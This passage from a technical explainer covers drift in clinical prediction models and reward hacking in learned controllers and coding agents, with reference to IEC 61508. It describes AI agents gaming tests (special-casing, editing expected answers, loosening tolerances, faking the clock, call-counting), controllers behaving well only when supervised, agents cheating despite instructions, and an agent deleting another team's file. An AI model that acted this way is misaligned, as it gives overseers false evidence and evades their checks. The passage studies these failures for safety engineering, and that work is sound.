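Here ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model's parameters. γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum (strong convexity). β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between successive models by at most εβ/γ, so the changes shrink if this number is below 1. In the bank example, the default rate moves by 5 points, then 1.25, then 0.31, each step a quarter of the last.

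Retraining may never settle if outcomes respond too strongly to the model's predictions. Suppose the hospital treats patients only if their predicted risk is above 30%. Patients in the alert group have a 50% risk of deteriorating without treatment and a 12.5% risk with it. A model retrained on the records of these treated patients predicts a risk of 12.5% and raises no alerts. The patients then go untreated and half of them deteriorate, so the next model raises the alerts again.

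A toy example in the 2020 paper alternates between predictions of 1 and 0 for the same reason. The threshold causes this because a tiny drop in the predicted risk, from just above 30% to just below it, removes the treatment entirely, and no finite ε can describe such a jump.

The theorem also requires strong convexity. Perdomo and colleagues show that without it, retraining can fail to converge even when the model changes the data only slightly. Neural networks generally do not have a strongly convex loss, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the camera model in the warehouse. The theorem further assumes that the same model always produces the same data, so it does not cover outside changes such as a new disease.

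Later research relaxes some of the conditions. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) reviews proofs that retraining can settle when several models retrain at once, or when a small enough share of the training data comes from earlier models. These results still depend on assumptions about how strongly the data respond to the models. A model that affects the outcomes but not the inputs causes pure concept drift, and *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) calls this effect "outcome performativity".

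### Slow changes in kidney injury and heart surgery

Hospitals record what happens to their patients, so researchers can compare predicted risks with outcomes over many years. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the event occurs. For example, about 10% of the patients to whom it gives a 10% risk should have the event. A model can lose its calibration and keep the same AUC, because AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk.

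If a model gave the exact risk for every input, data drift alone could not worsen its calibration, so any worsening would mean that P(Y|X) had changed. Real models only approximate the risk, and data drift can worsen their calibration too, so poor calibration is a sign of concept drift but not proof of it.

*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017) describes seven models built from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested on admissions from the following nine years. All seven ranked patients about as well at the end as at the start, but they overestimated the risk of acute kidney injury. The overestimates grew over time in the regression models and stayed small in the random forest and the neural network.

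*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports that the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over this period, while patients became older and more of them had diabetes or cancer. Davis and colleagues link the growing overestimates mainly to the falling injury rate, which is the finding that Challen and colleagues cite. The differences between the models coincided with changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. The study therefore shows a mixture of data drift and concept drift. The mixture also depends on the outcome being predicted. Davis's thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017), found that models of death within 30 days lost calibration partly because the mix of patients changed.

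The evidence of concept drift is stronger for EuroSCORE, a model that predicts the risk of death in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports the model's results for 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. The average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%.

The formula stayed the same, so the predictions can only have risen because the patients' recorded characteristics changed. Judging by those characteristics, surgeons were operating on sicker people, yet fewer died. Most likely, surgery and aftercare improved, so a patient with the same record had a better chance of survival.

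### The sepsis alert of 2020

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee responsible, say that COVID-19 had fundamentally changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A feverish patient was now much more likely to have a virus that was absent from the model's training data.

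*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of patients who triggered an alert from the same model each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% three weeks after. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

These figures do not show how much of the increase was due to concept drift. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and Wong and colleagues did not check how many alerts were correct. The evidence that the meaning of fever had changed is the doctors' clinical judgment. The hospital acted after nurses complained about the number of alerts, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

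### Newer hospital studies

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a score that covers more than five million US veterans and predicts whether they will die or enter hospital within 90 days. Among the 10% of veterans with the highest scores, 18.3% of those scored in 2016 died or entered hospital in that period, compared with 14.3% of those scored in 2020. This drop meant about 18,000 more false positives.

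The average predicted risk was 3.7% in both years, while the actual rate fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Precision fell by a similar proportion, about a fifth. The score still flagged about 48% of the people who died or entered hospital, so it separated them from the others roughly as well as before. The main change was that the same predicted risk now corresponded to a lower actual risk.

This pattern suggests concept drift, but Kolla and colleagues did not measure whether the relation between inputs and outcomes changed. They associate the decline with the pandemic, when some people avoided hospitals. But precision had already fallen to 15.7% for scores from December 2019, whose outcomes they measured in March 2020. The pandemic had barely begun to affect American hospitals by then, so it probably does not explain the whole decline.

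A model that ranks patients well by their risk of admission may still predict the number of beds needed badly. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a model for predicting admissions from emergency departments, which was trained on data from 2016 and 2017 and run on the next six years. Its AUC, which measures ranking, rose from 0.860 on the training data to an average of 0.875 afterwards, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have thought the model was improving. But its average daily error in predicting the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42, and most of the deterioration occurred between 2020 and 2022.

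Performance can also fall without a pandemic. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which the models did not change. The calibration slope is 1 when predicted risks are spread correctly and below 1 when a model overestimates high risks and underestimates low ones. For a sepsis model, the slope fell from 0.99 before deployment to 0.86 in the first six months and 0.69 after that. The model's AUC fell less over the same periods, from 0.80 to 0.79 and then to 0.75.

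In Kopanitsa's study, the loss of calibration was more closely associated with missing and late data than with changes in the patients' demographics, but the study did not establish that the gaps caused the decline. Missing data can cause concept drift if the reason for the gap changes. For example, a blood test result might once have been missing mainly because the doctor thought the patient was too healthy to need the test. If the laboratory becomes slower, results will also be missing for very sick patients whose tests are still under way. The model receives the same blank field in both cases, but the blank no longer suggests a healthy patient.

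Not every old model deteriorates this much. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl et al., 2022) tested a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 on patients from 2017–2019. Among 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, it would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than in its original period. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the hospital does with the alerts. If an alert leads to a blood test, seven extra tests may do little harm, but the patient whose sepsis is missed could die.

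## Reward hacking in learned controllers

Unlike data drift and concept drift, reward hacking begins in training, when an algorithm improves a score that leaves out something the designers care about.

In reinforcement learning, a controller observes a state, such as the vehicle's position and the people nearby, and picks an action, such as a turn or a change of speed. It then receives a numerical reward. This happens many thousands of times, usually in a simulator. The controller picks actions using a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability for each possible action. The training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by a high total reward become more likely. Nobody labels the right action, so the reward is the only specification of the task.

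### A higher score with more collisions

Suppose the developers of the warehouse vehicle set its hourly reward to the number of deliveries minus twice the number of emergency stops. The vehicle could learn a careful policy, or it could learn to cut blind corners, where the camera detects people too late to trigger a stop.

| Per hour | Careful policy | Corner-cutting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 20 | 24 |
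| Emergency stops | 2 | 0.5 |
| Reward | 20 − 4 = 16 | 24 − 1 = 23 |
| Collisions | 0.00001 | 0.001 |

The developers subtracted points for stops because a careful vehicle stops when it has come too close to someone. At a blind corner, however, the vehicle can come just as close without stopping, so training favours the corner-cutting policy even though it has a hundred times as many collisions.

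The obvious repair is to subtract a penalty C for each collision. The careful policy then scores higher only if:

16 − 0.00001C > 23 − 0.001C

This requires C to be above about 7,070, which equals the reward for roughly 350 hours of deliveries at the careful pace. A penalty of 1,000, or 500 times the penalty of 2 for a stop, would still leave the corner-cutting policy ahead, 22 to 15.99.

Even a large enough collision penalty has no effect until the vehicle collides with someone in training. The corner-cutting policy averages one collision per 1,000 hours, so in a 100-hour acceptance test it would have none nine times out of ten, and it would beat the careful policy on every number in the test report.

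### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define the problem by comparing policies in pairs. Let J_proxy(π) be the average proxy reward of a policy π, and J_true(π) its average true reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the score and makes the behaviour worse.

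"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone at 1 and cleaning the other two rooms at 0, although the two rooms are worth 2 to the owner and the attic only 1.

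Whether a proxy is hackable depends on the rooms' values as much as on what the proxy omits. A proxy that gives 1 for every room is unhackable if the true values are 2 for the kitchen and 1 and 1.5 for the other two rooms. If the kitchen's true value rises to 3, it is worth more than the other two rooms together, but the proxy still gives them twice the kitchen's score. A proxy can therefore become hackable after training if the owner's needs change.

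In this example, the robot has only eight policies, one for each combination of rooms. Most controllers can also vary the probability of each action, which makes unhackable proxies extremely rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when all policies of this kind are considered, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

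A simplified version of the proof shows why. Suppose one policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. Each morning, the vehicle follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, both average rewards rise steadily. Now suppose a third policy earns the same average true reward as the mixture with λ = 0.6 and the same average proxy reward as the mixture with λ = 0.8. The mixture with λ = 0.7 then earns more true reward than this policy but less proxy reward, so the proxy is hackable. The rewards avoid such a conflict only if the two values of λ are equal for every policy, in which case both rewards rank all policies alike. A longer proof covers controllers that cannot remember the morning's draw.

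The problem remains even among policies that score almost as well as possible on the proxy. But if a company chooses among a few fixed controllers, there is always an informative, unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward, though the company still has to find it.

The theorem does not show that training will find the harmful policy. The definition also counts harmless conflicts, such as a policy that scores very poorly but would do enormous good. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict.

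Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start instead from the way designers choose a proxy. Designers usually have some normal behaviour in mind, which the paper calls the base policy. A reward counts as a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is above zero over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse than the base policy:

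J_true(π) < J_true(π_base)

This definition excludes rewards that were never reasonable. If a programmer accidentally reversed the sign of the true reward, training would produce terrible behaviour, but nobody would call this reward hacking. The definition also gives a practical threshold, because a company whose new controller falls below it would do better to keep the old one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

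If the penalty for a collision is 100,000, the careful policy has a true reward of 16 − 1 = 15 and the corner-cutting policy has 23 − 100 = −77. With the careful policy as the base, the corner-cutting policy counts as reward hacking under both definitions.

### How reward hacking causes data drift

A policy's average reward depends on how often it visits each combination of state s and action a. Laidlaw and colleagues call this distribution the occupancy measure, written μ_π:

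J(π) = Σ μ_π(s,a) × reward(s,a)

The formula has the same form as the expected loss, but here the policy determines the frequencies. Training changes μ_π and may shift the controller towards states that the designers never considered when they chose the proxy.

In a traffic simulation used by Laidlaw and colleagues, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with simulated human drivers. The cars are rewarded for average speed, which is a reasonable proxy for short journeys as long as everyone drives normally. The trained cars block the on-ramps, which speeds up traffic on the motorway but leaves the cars behind them waiting indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp permanently, so observing normal driving would not have revealed that the proxy fails in this case.

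In the warehouse, the change also affects the camera model. Its testers recorded images from a vehicle that took corners slowly. With the new controller, the camera records more images in which a person appears suddenly, close up and half hidden by a rack. This is data drift, even though neither the building nor the people in it have changed.

Drift caused by the controller can also be worse than drift from outside. Fog occurs whether or not the camera can cope with it, but training steers the vehicle towards places where the camera misses people, because each avoided stop earns as much reward as two deliveries.

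### Traffic, epidemics and insulin

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how often reward hacking occurs as controllers become more capable. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: managing road traffic, responding to COVID-19, dosing insulin and playing an Atari game. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy and measured the true reward each network earned. In five of the nine cases, larger networks did worse on the true reward.

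| Task | True objective | Fault in the proxy | Fall in the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short journeys, little acceleration | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Sudden |
| Traffic | Short journeys, little acceleration | Speed in place of journey time | Sudden |
| Traffic | Short journeys, little acceleration | Speed measured only near the merge | Sudden |
| COVID-19 | Balance of health, economic and political costs | No political cost | Sudden |
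| Insulin | Low cost of treatment | Health risk in place of cost | Gradual |

In the traffic task with speed as the proxy, smaller networks let a car merge and slowed the others slightly. Above a certain size, the networks stopped the car on the ramp. In the epidemic task, the larger network imposed restrictions before visible signs of infection appeared. This kept hospital use and average restrictions low but would have been politically damaging.

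The insulin result is an unusual example of harm because the harm was financial. The larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but they used so much insulin that treatment cost more, even counting the savings from the emergency visits they prevented. Laidlaw and colleagues' version is much closer to a safety problem because it makes cost the proxy and the patient's health the true objective.

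Factors other than network size also affected the true reward. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In the epidemic task, the true reward fell slightly when more testing gave the controller better information.

The sudden drops are a particular problem for safety assessment. Pan and colleagues found that the true reward can improve over several upgrades to a small network and then fall without much warning. A good test record for one version of a controller is therefore weak evidence about a larger one trained on the same reward.

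In most cases the two rewards remained strongly correlated even after training had lowered the true reward, so a positive correlation did not prevent the problem either.

### Faulty rewards in driving research

Pan and colleagues deliberately built faults into their reward functions. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked for unintended faults in other researchers' reward functions. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten in detail. For nine of these, they could compare the total reward for a drive that crashes halfway with the total for staying parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher total.

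They also calculated how much risk each reward tolerates. If p is the probability of a successful trip, driving and staying parked are equally good when:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

The total reward for a trip can be used to calculate the crash rate at which a reward function stops favouring driving. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would still have favoured driving at 2,000 times the estimated crash rate of a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

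The same check, applied to the warehouse vehicle's collision penalty, shows that a penalty can rank two known policies correctly and still be far too small for a third. A parked vehicle scores 0. With a penalty of 7,071, a vehicle that scores 23 an hour before collisions beats a parked one as long as it collides less than about once every 307 hours. If the company wants a vehicle that scores 16 an hour to stay parked unless it can match the careful policy's rate of one collision in 100,000 hours, the penalty must be 16 / 0.00001, or 1.6 million.

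One objection to heavy penalties is that a vehicle that drives badly at first may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or raising the penalty gradually to its full value as the driving improves.

Many researchers also add rewards for behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues identified it in 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed. One reward penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

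*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) uses a safe form of hint, a bonus of γφ(s′) − φ(s) for moving from state s to state s′. The function φ is any score for states, such as closeness to the goal, and γ is the factor by which the algorithm discounts later rewards. Without discounting, the bonuses on a round trip add up to zero, so a robot cannot collect extra reward by driving in circles. This form leaves the best policy unchanged, so it cannot introduce a new fault or correct an existing one.

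All eight research groups that explained their method to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues suspect that researchers then usually train the final version for longer than the trial versions, in which case the trials would miss a fault that appears only after long training. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeated the criticism that driving research pays too little attention to reward design.

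### Evidence from machines in use

Knox and colleagues examined published reward functions rather than cars on public roads, and Pan, Laidlaw and their respective colleagues worked in simulators. Nobody appears to have published a rate of reward hacking for learned controllers in service.

The closest thing to field evidence is *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen of the accounts are first-hand and newly documented. The collection also includes physical manipulation tasks in which a system bypassed human oversight. Some accounts describe welcome discoveries, and others involve language models rather than machines. The cases were selected for being surprising, so they show that reward hacking occurs but can't be used to estimate how often.

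Reinforcement learning is already used outside games, and Dharna and colleagues mention data centres, high-altitude balloons and plasma control in fusion reactors. The lack of reported accidents is only mildly reassuring, because a company that monitors its controller with the same proxy it used for training will see good results even if the controller is exploiting that proxy. In the warehouse, a fleet of 100 corner-cutting vehicles would have a collision about every ten hours, which would reveal the fault quickly, but a single vehicle might run for six weeks before anyone was hurt.

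### Safe exploration

A controller that learns by trial and error may hurt someone even if its reward is perfect. Suppose a vehicle learns in a real warehouse, makes ten decisions a second and tries a random action in 1% of them. That is 360 random actions an hour. If one in 10,000 of these would hit a person, the vehicle would injure someone about once every 28 hours of operation.

To make exploration safe, Steimers and Schneider recommend a supervision function that takes control whenever it detects a safety risk. They also suggest including safety in the reward, for example by giving a vehicle points for its distance from people as well as for short routes.

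The extra points can create a new proxy. If the vehicle measures distance only to people the camera has detected, it will earn the most points where the camera detects nobody, including at blind corners. Something other than the camera, such as ceiling sensors, would have to measure the distance.

A controller can also learn to behave well only when supervised. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) includes a small grid world in which the shortest path crosses a forbidden cell. The simulator deducts points for crossing it only when a supervisor is present, although the true objective forbids it at all times. An ordinary learning algorithm crossed the cell when the supervisor was absent. A warehouse vehicle could behave the same way if its supervision function ran in training but was absent or less effective in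 service.

Training in a simulator avoids injuries, but controllers can also exploit faults in the simulator. In their Atari task, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it scored well by doing nothing. Such a policy is useless outside the simulator. A policy that depends on a subtler error, such as simulated brakes that never fade, might perform very well in simulation but fail to stop a real vehicle before it hits a pedestrian.

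### Detecting a hacked reward

Bad policies are hard to detect because engineers usually cannot observe the true reward. Pan and colleagues therefore tried to recognise them by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They used AUC to measure how well each detector ranked bad policies above acceptable ones, with 50% equivalent to guessing. One detector reached 88.9% on a traffic task but only 45.2% on the epidemic task. Another reached 88.1% on the epidemic task but 57.1% on one of the traffic tasks. These figures vary widely between tasks and are rough, since each task had only 10 to 23 policies, so they give an engineer little basis for choosing a detector for a new machine.

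*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) combined six detectors and tested them in 15 simulated environments. On 2,156 training episodes labelled by experts, 78.4% of the alarms were correct and the detectors found 81.7% of the hacked episodes. But two of the six detectors need the true reward to compare with the proxy, and a company would often not have it. The paper's countermeasures reduced reward hacking by up to 54.6% in controlled conditions. Shihab and colleagues expect worse results in practice, partly because of concept drift and the burden of false alarms.

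Bad behaviour can come from a bad reward or from incomplete learning. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise, places pits in a grid world and gives points for falling into one. Falling in becomes the best policy only if a pit is worth more than 7.774 points. With 20 points, the agent jumped into the nearest pit in all ten runs, which was the best policy for that reward. With 5 points, an agent also went for the pits, but only because it had not learned enough to find the better route.

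The two agents look the same from outside, but more training would help only the one with 5 points. In such a small world, engineers can calculate the best policy and tell which case they have. For a warehouse vehicle this is rarely possible, so they may not know whether to train for longer or rewrite the reward.

### Remedies during training

Steimers and Schneider recommend that an independent system verify the reward. Their example of reward hacking is a camera that earns reward for detecting people and so follows one person while missing events elsewhere. The verifying system should be able to learn and adapt. Alternatively, developers can train a reward function in advance on the desired outcomes alone, with no feedback from the controller.

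Opryshko and colleagues check each new experience before the controller learns from it. Their method trains one copy of the controller with the experience and another without it. It then predicts the return of both copies, using reward and value estimates learned earlier from data without reward hacking. If the experience would lower the predicted return, the method discards it. In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, controllers with this check performed about as well as controllers trained on the true reward. The robot tasks included false bonuses from simulated sensor faults.

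If the predictions are never wrong by more than ε, accepting an experience can reduce the true return by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out. This limit applies to each decision, so small losses could still add up. The check also depends on the initial data. Careful driving in the warehouse would almost never include a collision, so a predictor trained on it would not flag a fast route with few stops. The method seems better suited to catching false bonuses than dangers that the reward has always left out.

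Laidlaw and colleagues instead subtract a penalty when the controller departs from the base policy. They compared a penalty on changes in its actions with one on changes in the situations it reaches. The table shows only true rewards, and values closer to zero are better.

| | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2,280 | −12.26 | −72,600 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57,380 | −29.57 | −599,000 |
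| Proxy, penalty on actions | −1,330 | −12.20 | −73,400 |
| Proxy, penalty on situations | −1,150 | −11.17 | −47,600 |
| Trained on the true reward | −930 | −2.65 | −43,400 |

In the insulin task, keeping the controller's actions similar is not enough to keep the patient safe. A controller that gives slightly less insulin each time hardly changes any single dose, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. The penalty on situations captures this drift because it depends on the patient's blood sugar.

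The penalty rests on a theorem. The density ratio usually compares how often a situation occurs in use and in testing, but here it compares the new policy with the base policy. The χ² divergence is the average density ratio under the new policy, minus 1. With σ for the standard deviation of each reward under the base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove:

gain in true reward / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

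Suppose the vehicle used to spend 1% of its time at blind corners and now spends 20% there, with no other change. The density ratio is 20 at corners and about 0.81 elsewhere, so χ² is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 0.81 − 1 ≈ 3.6. With a correlation of 0.9, the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the proxy rises by more than 0.83 standard deviations. If time at corners had risen only to 2%, a rise of about 0.04 standard deviations would be enough.

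The guarantee excludes situations that the base policy never reaches, and it requires the correlation between the proxy and true rewards, which is hard to measure when the harm is rare. If each hour is one case, the proxy has a standard deviation of 5, and each collision reduces the true reward by 100,000, then the true reward under the careful policy has a standard deviation of about 316, almost all of it due to collisions. The correlation is only about 0.02. But 1,000 hours of records would probably include no collision, so the two rewards would appear perfectly correlated, and an engineer who relied on these records would use almost no penalty. With the real correlation, the theorem guarantees practically no improvement over the careful policy.

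Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the controller against the worst true reward that is consistent with an assumed correlation between the proxy and true rewards. In simulations that included traffic, an epidemic and insulin dosing, their controllers achieved better worst-case results than those of Laidlaw and colleagues and similar true rewards. They also point out that Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the penalty's strength, which is impossible when the true reward is unknown.

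Liu and colleagues still have to assume a correlation, and they say there is no principled way to choose one. They used 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for insulin. Their reported rewards exclude runs in which a controller entered situations that the base policy had never visited, although these may be the most important runs for a safety engineer. They reported separately how often such situations occurred.

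A different approach is to give less weight to uncertain rewards. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces a reward when several neural networks disagree about an action's value or when three simulated annotators disagree about how good the action is. This reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in grid worlds. The method assumes that the reward is most wrong where uncertainty is greatest. Blind corners in the warehouse may violate this assumption, because after enough training every network would agree that the fast route earns more, and so would annotators who saw only deliveries and stops.

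Developers could also stop training early or restrict the policies that training can reach. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several proposals for such limits on optimisation. Skalse and colleagues conclude from their theorem that any method based on optimising a reward needs a limit of this kind. A controller limited in this way also misses real improvements.

### Why safety constraints do not repair a wrong reward

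Constrained reinforcement learning maximises the reward while keeping another quantity, such as the number of emergency stops, within a limit. Singha points out that a controller can satisfy every safety constraint and still hack its reward. If the company allowed at most two emergency stops an hour, the corner-cutting policy would satisfy the constraint more easily than the careful one. A limit on collisions would constrain the right quantity, but checking whether a single vehicle met it would take thousands of hours of driving.

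Laidlaw and colleagues argue that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing the reward to choosing the constraints. Constraints are useful in the 2026 cleaning grid world because its designers built in a known gap between the proxy and the true objective. They could choose a constraint for that gap and measure its effect exactly, whereas engineers with a real machine have to find the gap first.

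Hard limits on a controller's actions can prevent injuries even when the reward is wrong. A low speed limit at blind corners would protect people there if staff had marked every such corner on the map. The reward would still favour any other route where the camera detects people too late, such as an aisle that staff had narrowed with stacked pallets the day before.

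## Reward hacking by AI agents that write or test safety software

TR 5469 also covers AI systems that engineers use to design and develop safety functions. In the warehouse example, the company might ask a coding agent to write the vehicle's conventional braking software. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs programs and reads the results until it has finished a task. The braking software would contain no neural network, but it may still be dangerous if the agent learned to hack rewards in training.

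Developers often train coding agents by reinforcement learning, rewarding code that passes automated tests. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, call the program that gives the reward a verifier. An "accepted error" is an answer that satisfies the verifier but fails the intended task. Passing the tests is only a proxy for correctness, so an agent can raise its score by writing incorrect code that passes.

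### Passing a test without doing the task

Suppose the vehicle brakes like the sliding carriage described earlier, so it needs 0.5v + v²/2 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second. The agent has to write a function that calculates this distance. The tests check it at 1, 1.5 and 2 m/s, where the correct answers are 1.0, 1.875 and 3.0 m. A faulty function can pass in several ways:

- **Special-casing the tests.** The function returns the expected answers at the three tested speeds and 1.0 m at every other speed. From 1.8 m/s the vehicle needs 2.52 m, so it would start to brake about 1.5 m too late.
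- **Editing the tests.** The agent changes the expected answer at 2 m/s to match whatever its code returns.
- **Weakening a check.** The agent raises the permitted error from 1 cm to 1.5 m, and a function that always returns 2 m then passes.

Reward hacking damages the test evidence as well as the code. Suppose a programmer's honest mistake makes a function return the wrong distance at 20% of speeds. Ten tests at random speeds would all miss the mistake with a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and twenty tests with a probability of about 1%. An agent that special-cases every test it can read will pass them all, whether there are ten or a thousand, so adding more visible tests does not help.

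Under IEC 61508, companies can submit evidence of good process, including test records, in place of a measured rate of systematic failures. If an agent has altered the tests, the company may submit false evidence without knowing it.

### Tool classes in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 already has rules for software tools that engineers use during development. EL-Sayed's presentation on tool qualification, *IEC 61508* (2024), describes the three tool classes in the standard's 2010 edition. The last column shows where a coding agent seems to belong.

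| Class | Effect on the safety software | Conventional example | Possible use of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Contributes nothing to the executable code, directly or indirectly | Text editor | Sorting project emails |
| T2 | Can fail to reveal a defect but cannot directly create one | Static analysis tool | Writing tests |
| T3 | Produces output that can contribute to the executable code, so it can introduce a defect | Optimising compiler | Writing code |

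An agent that only writes tests belongs in T2 as long as it cannot change the program. If it can edit every file, it would be a T3 tool, because it might alter the braking function until its own tests pass. An agent that writes both the code and the tests can introduce a defect and hide it. A compiler and a static analysis tool from different suppliers are much less likely to fail together in this way.

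Engineers need evidence that a T3 tool conforms to its specification or documentation, and they must qualify each new version. A language model has no specification comparable to the programming language standard for a compiler, for the same reason that the camera model has none.

EL-Sayed criticises the 2010 edition because it does not scale its requirements for T2 and T3 tools with the SIL or require a risk assessment of them. The third edition adds an annex of requirements for such tools, according to IEC (2026). In EL-Sayed's outline of the new approach, a tool that generates code for a SIL 3 function needs the lowest of four confidence levels if engineers can detect its errors in its direct input or output. It needs the second level if they can detect the errors only in data derived from that input or output, and the third if they cannot detect them in either place.

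At the third level, the outline highly recommends evidence of how the tool's developers specified and verified it. This evidence would be hard to produce for a language model, so companies will probably rely on checking the agent's output instead. The agent must then have no influence over the check. A 2025 draft from the IEC defines "direct verification" as verification that does not depend on any other software tool. A code review by an engineer can meet this definition, but an automated test cannot because it needs other software to run, which the agent may even have written.

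### Experiments on test gaming

In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, observed increasingly sophisticated cheating by models such as OpenAI's o3. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, cite a case in which a model fooled the scoring program by replacing the function that reads the time. The same trick could let braking software pass a test of its reaction time, however slowly the software reacted. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* adapted a METR scenario and several others to test five models. o3 cheated by far the most, often after the experimenters had told it not to.

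Zhong and colleagues wanted to measure cheating without judging each case, so they took coding tasks from existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. An agent could then pass only by violating the specification. In some tasks they changed one expected answer, and in others they kept the original test and added a contradictory copy, so that no ordinary function could pass both. They instructed the agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any flawed test.

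On realistic projects with many files, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of the tasks with one changed answer and in 54% of the contradictory versions. On short, self-contained programming problems with one changed answer, it cheated in 2.9%. Safety software is usually closer to the larger projects.

Some of the cheats were more elaborate than editing or special-casing a test. Models returned an object that counted as equal to anything, or counted the test's calls to a function and changed the answer accordingly. A braking function that counted its calls could behave differently in service than in the test. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which engineers can discover by comparing files. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

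Newer models can cheat much less often. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

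In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports that Gray Swan ran scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. The definition of cheating included more than test gaming. In one run, an agent told to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file another team was using. A low overall cheating rate therefore does not show how an agent would behave when it could edit a failing test.

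Measured rates of cheating also depend on how researchers detect it. Britain's AI Security Institute used a language model to look for forbidden actions in its evaluations and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, because the model may miss some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting opportunities to cheat and using software to detect when an agent takes one.

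### What the rates mean for safety software

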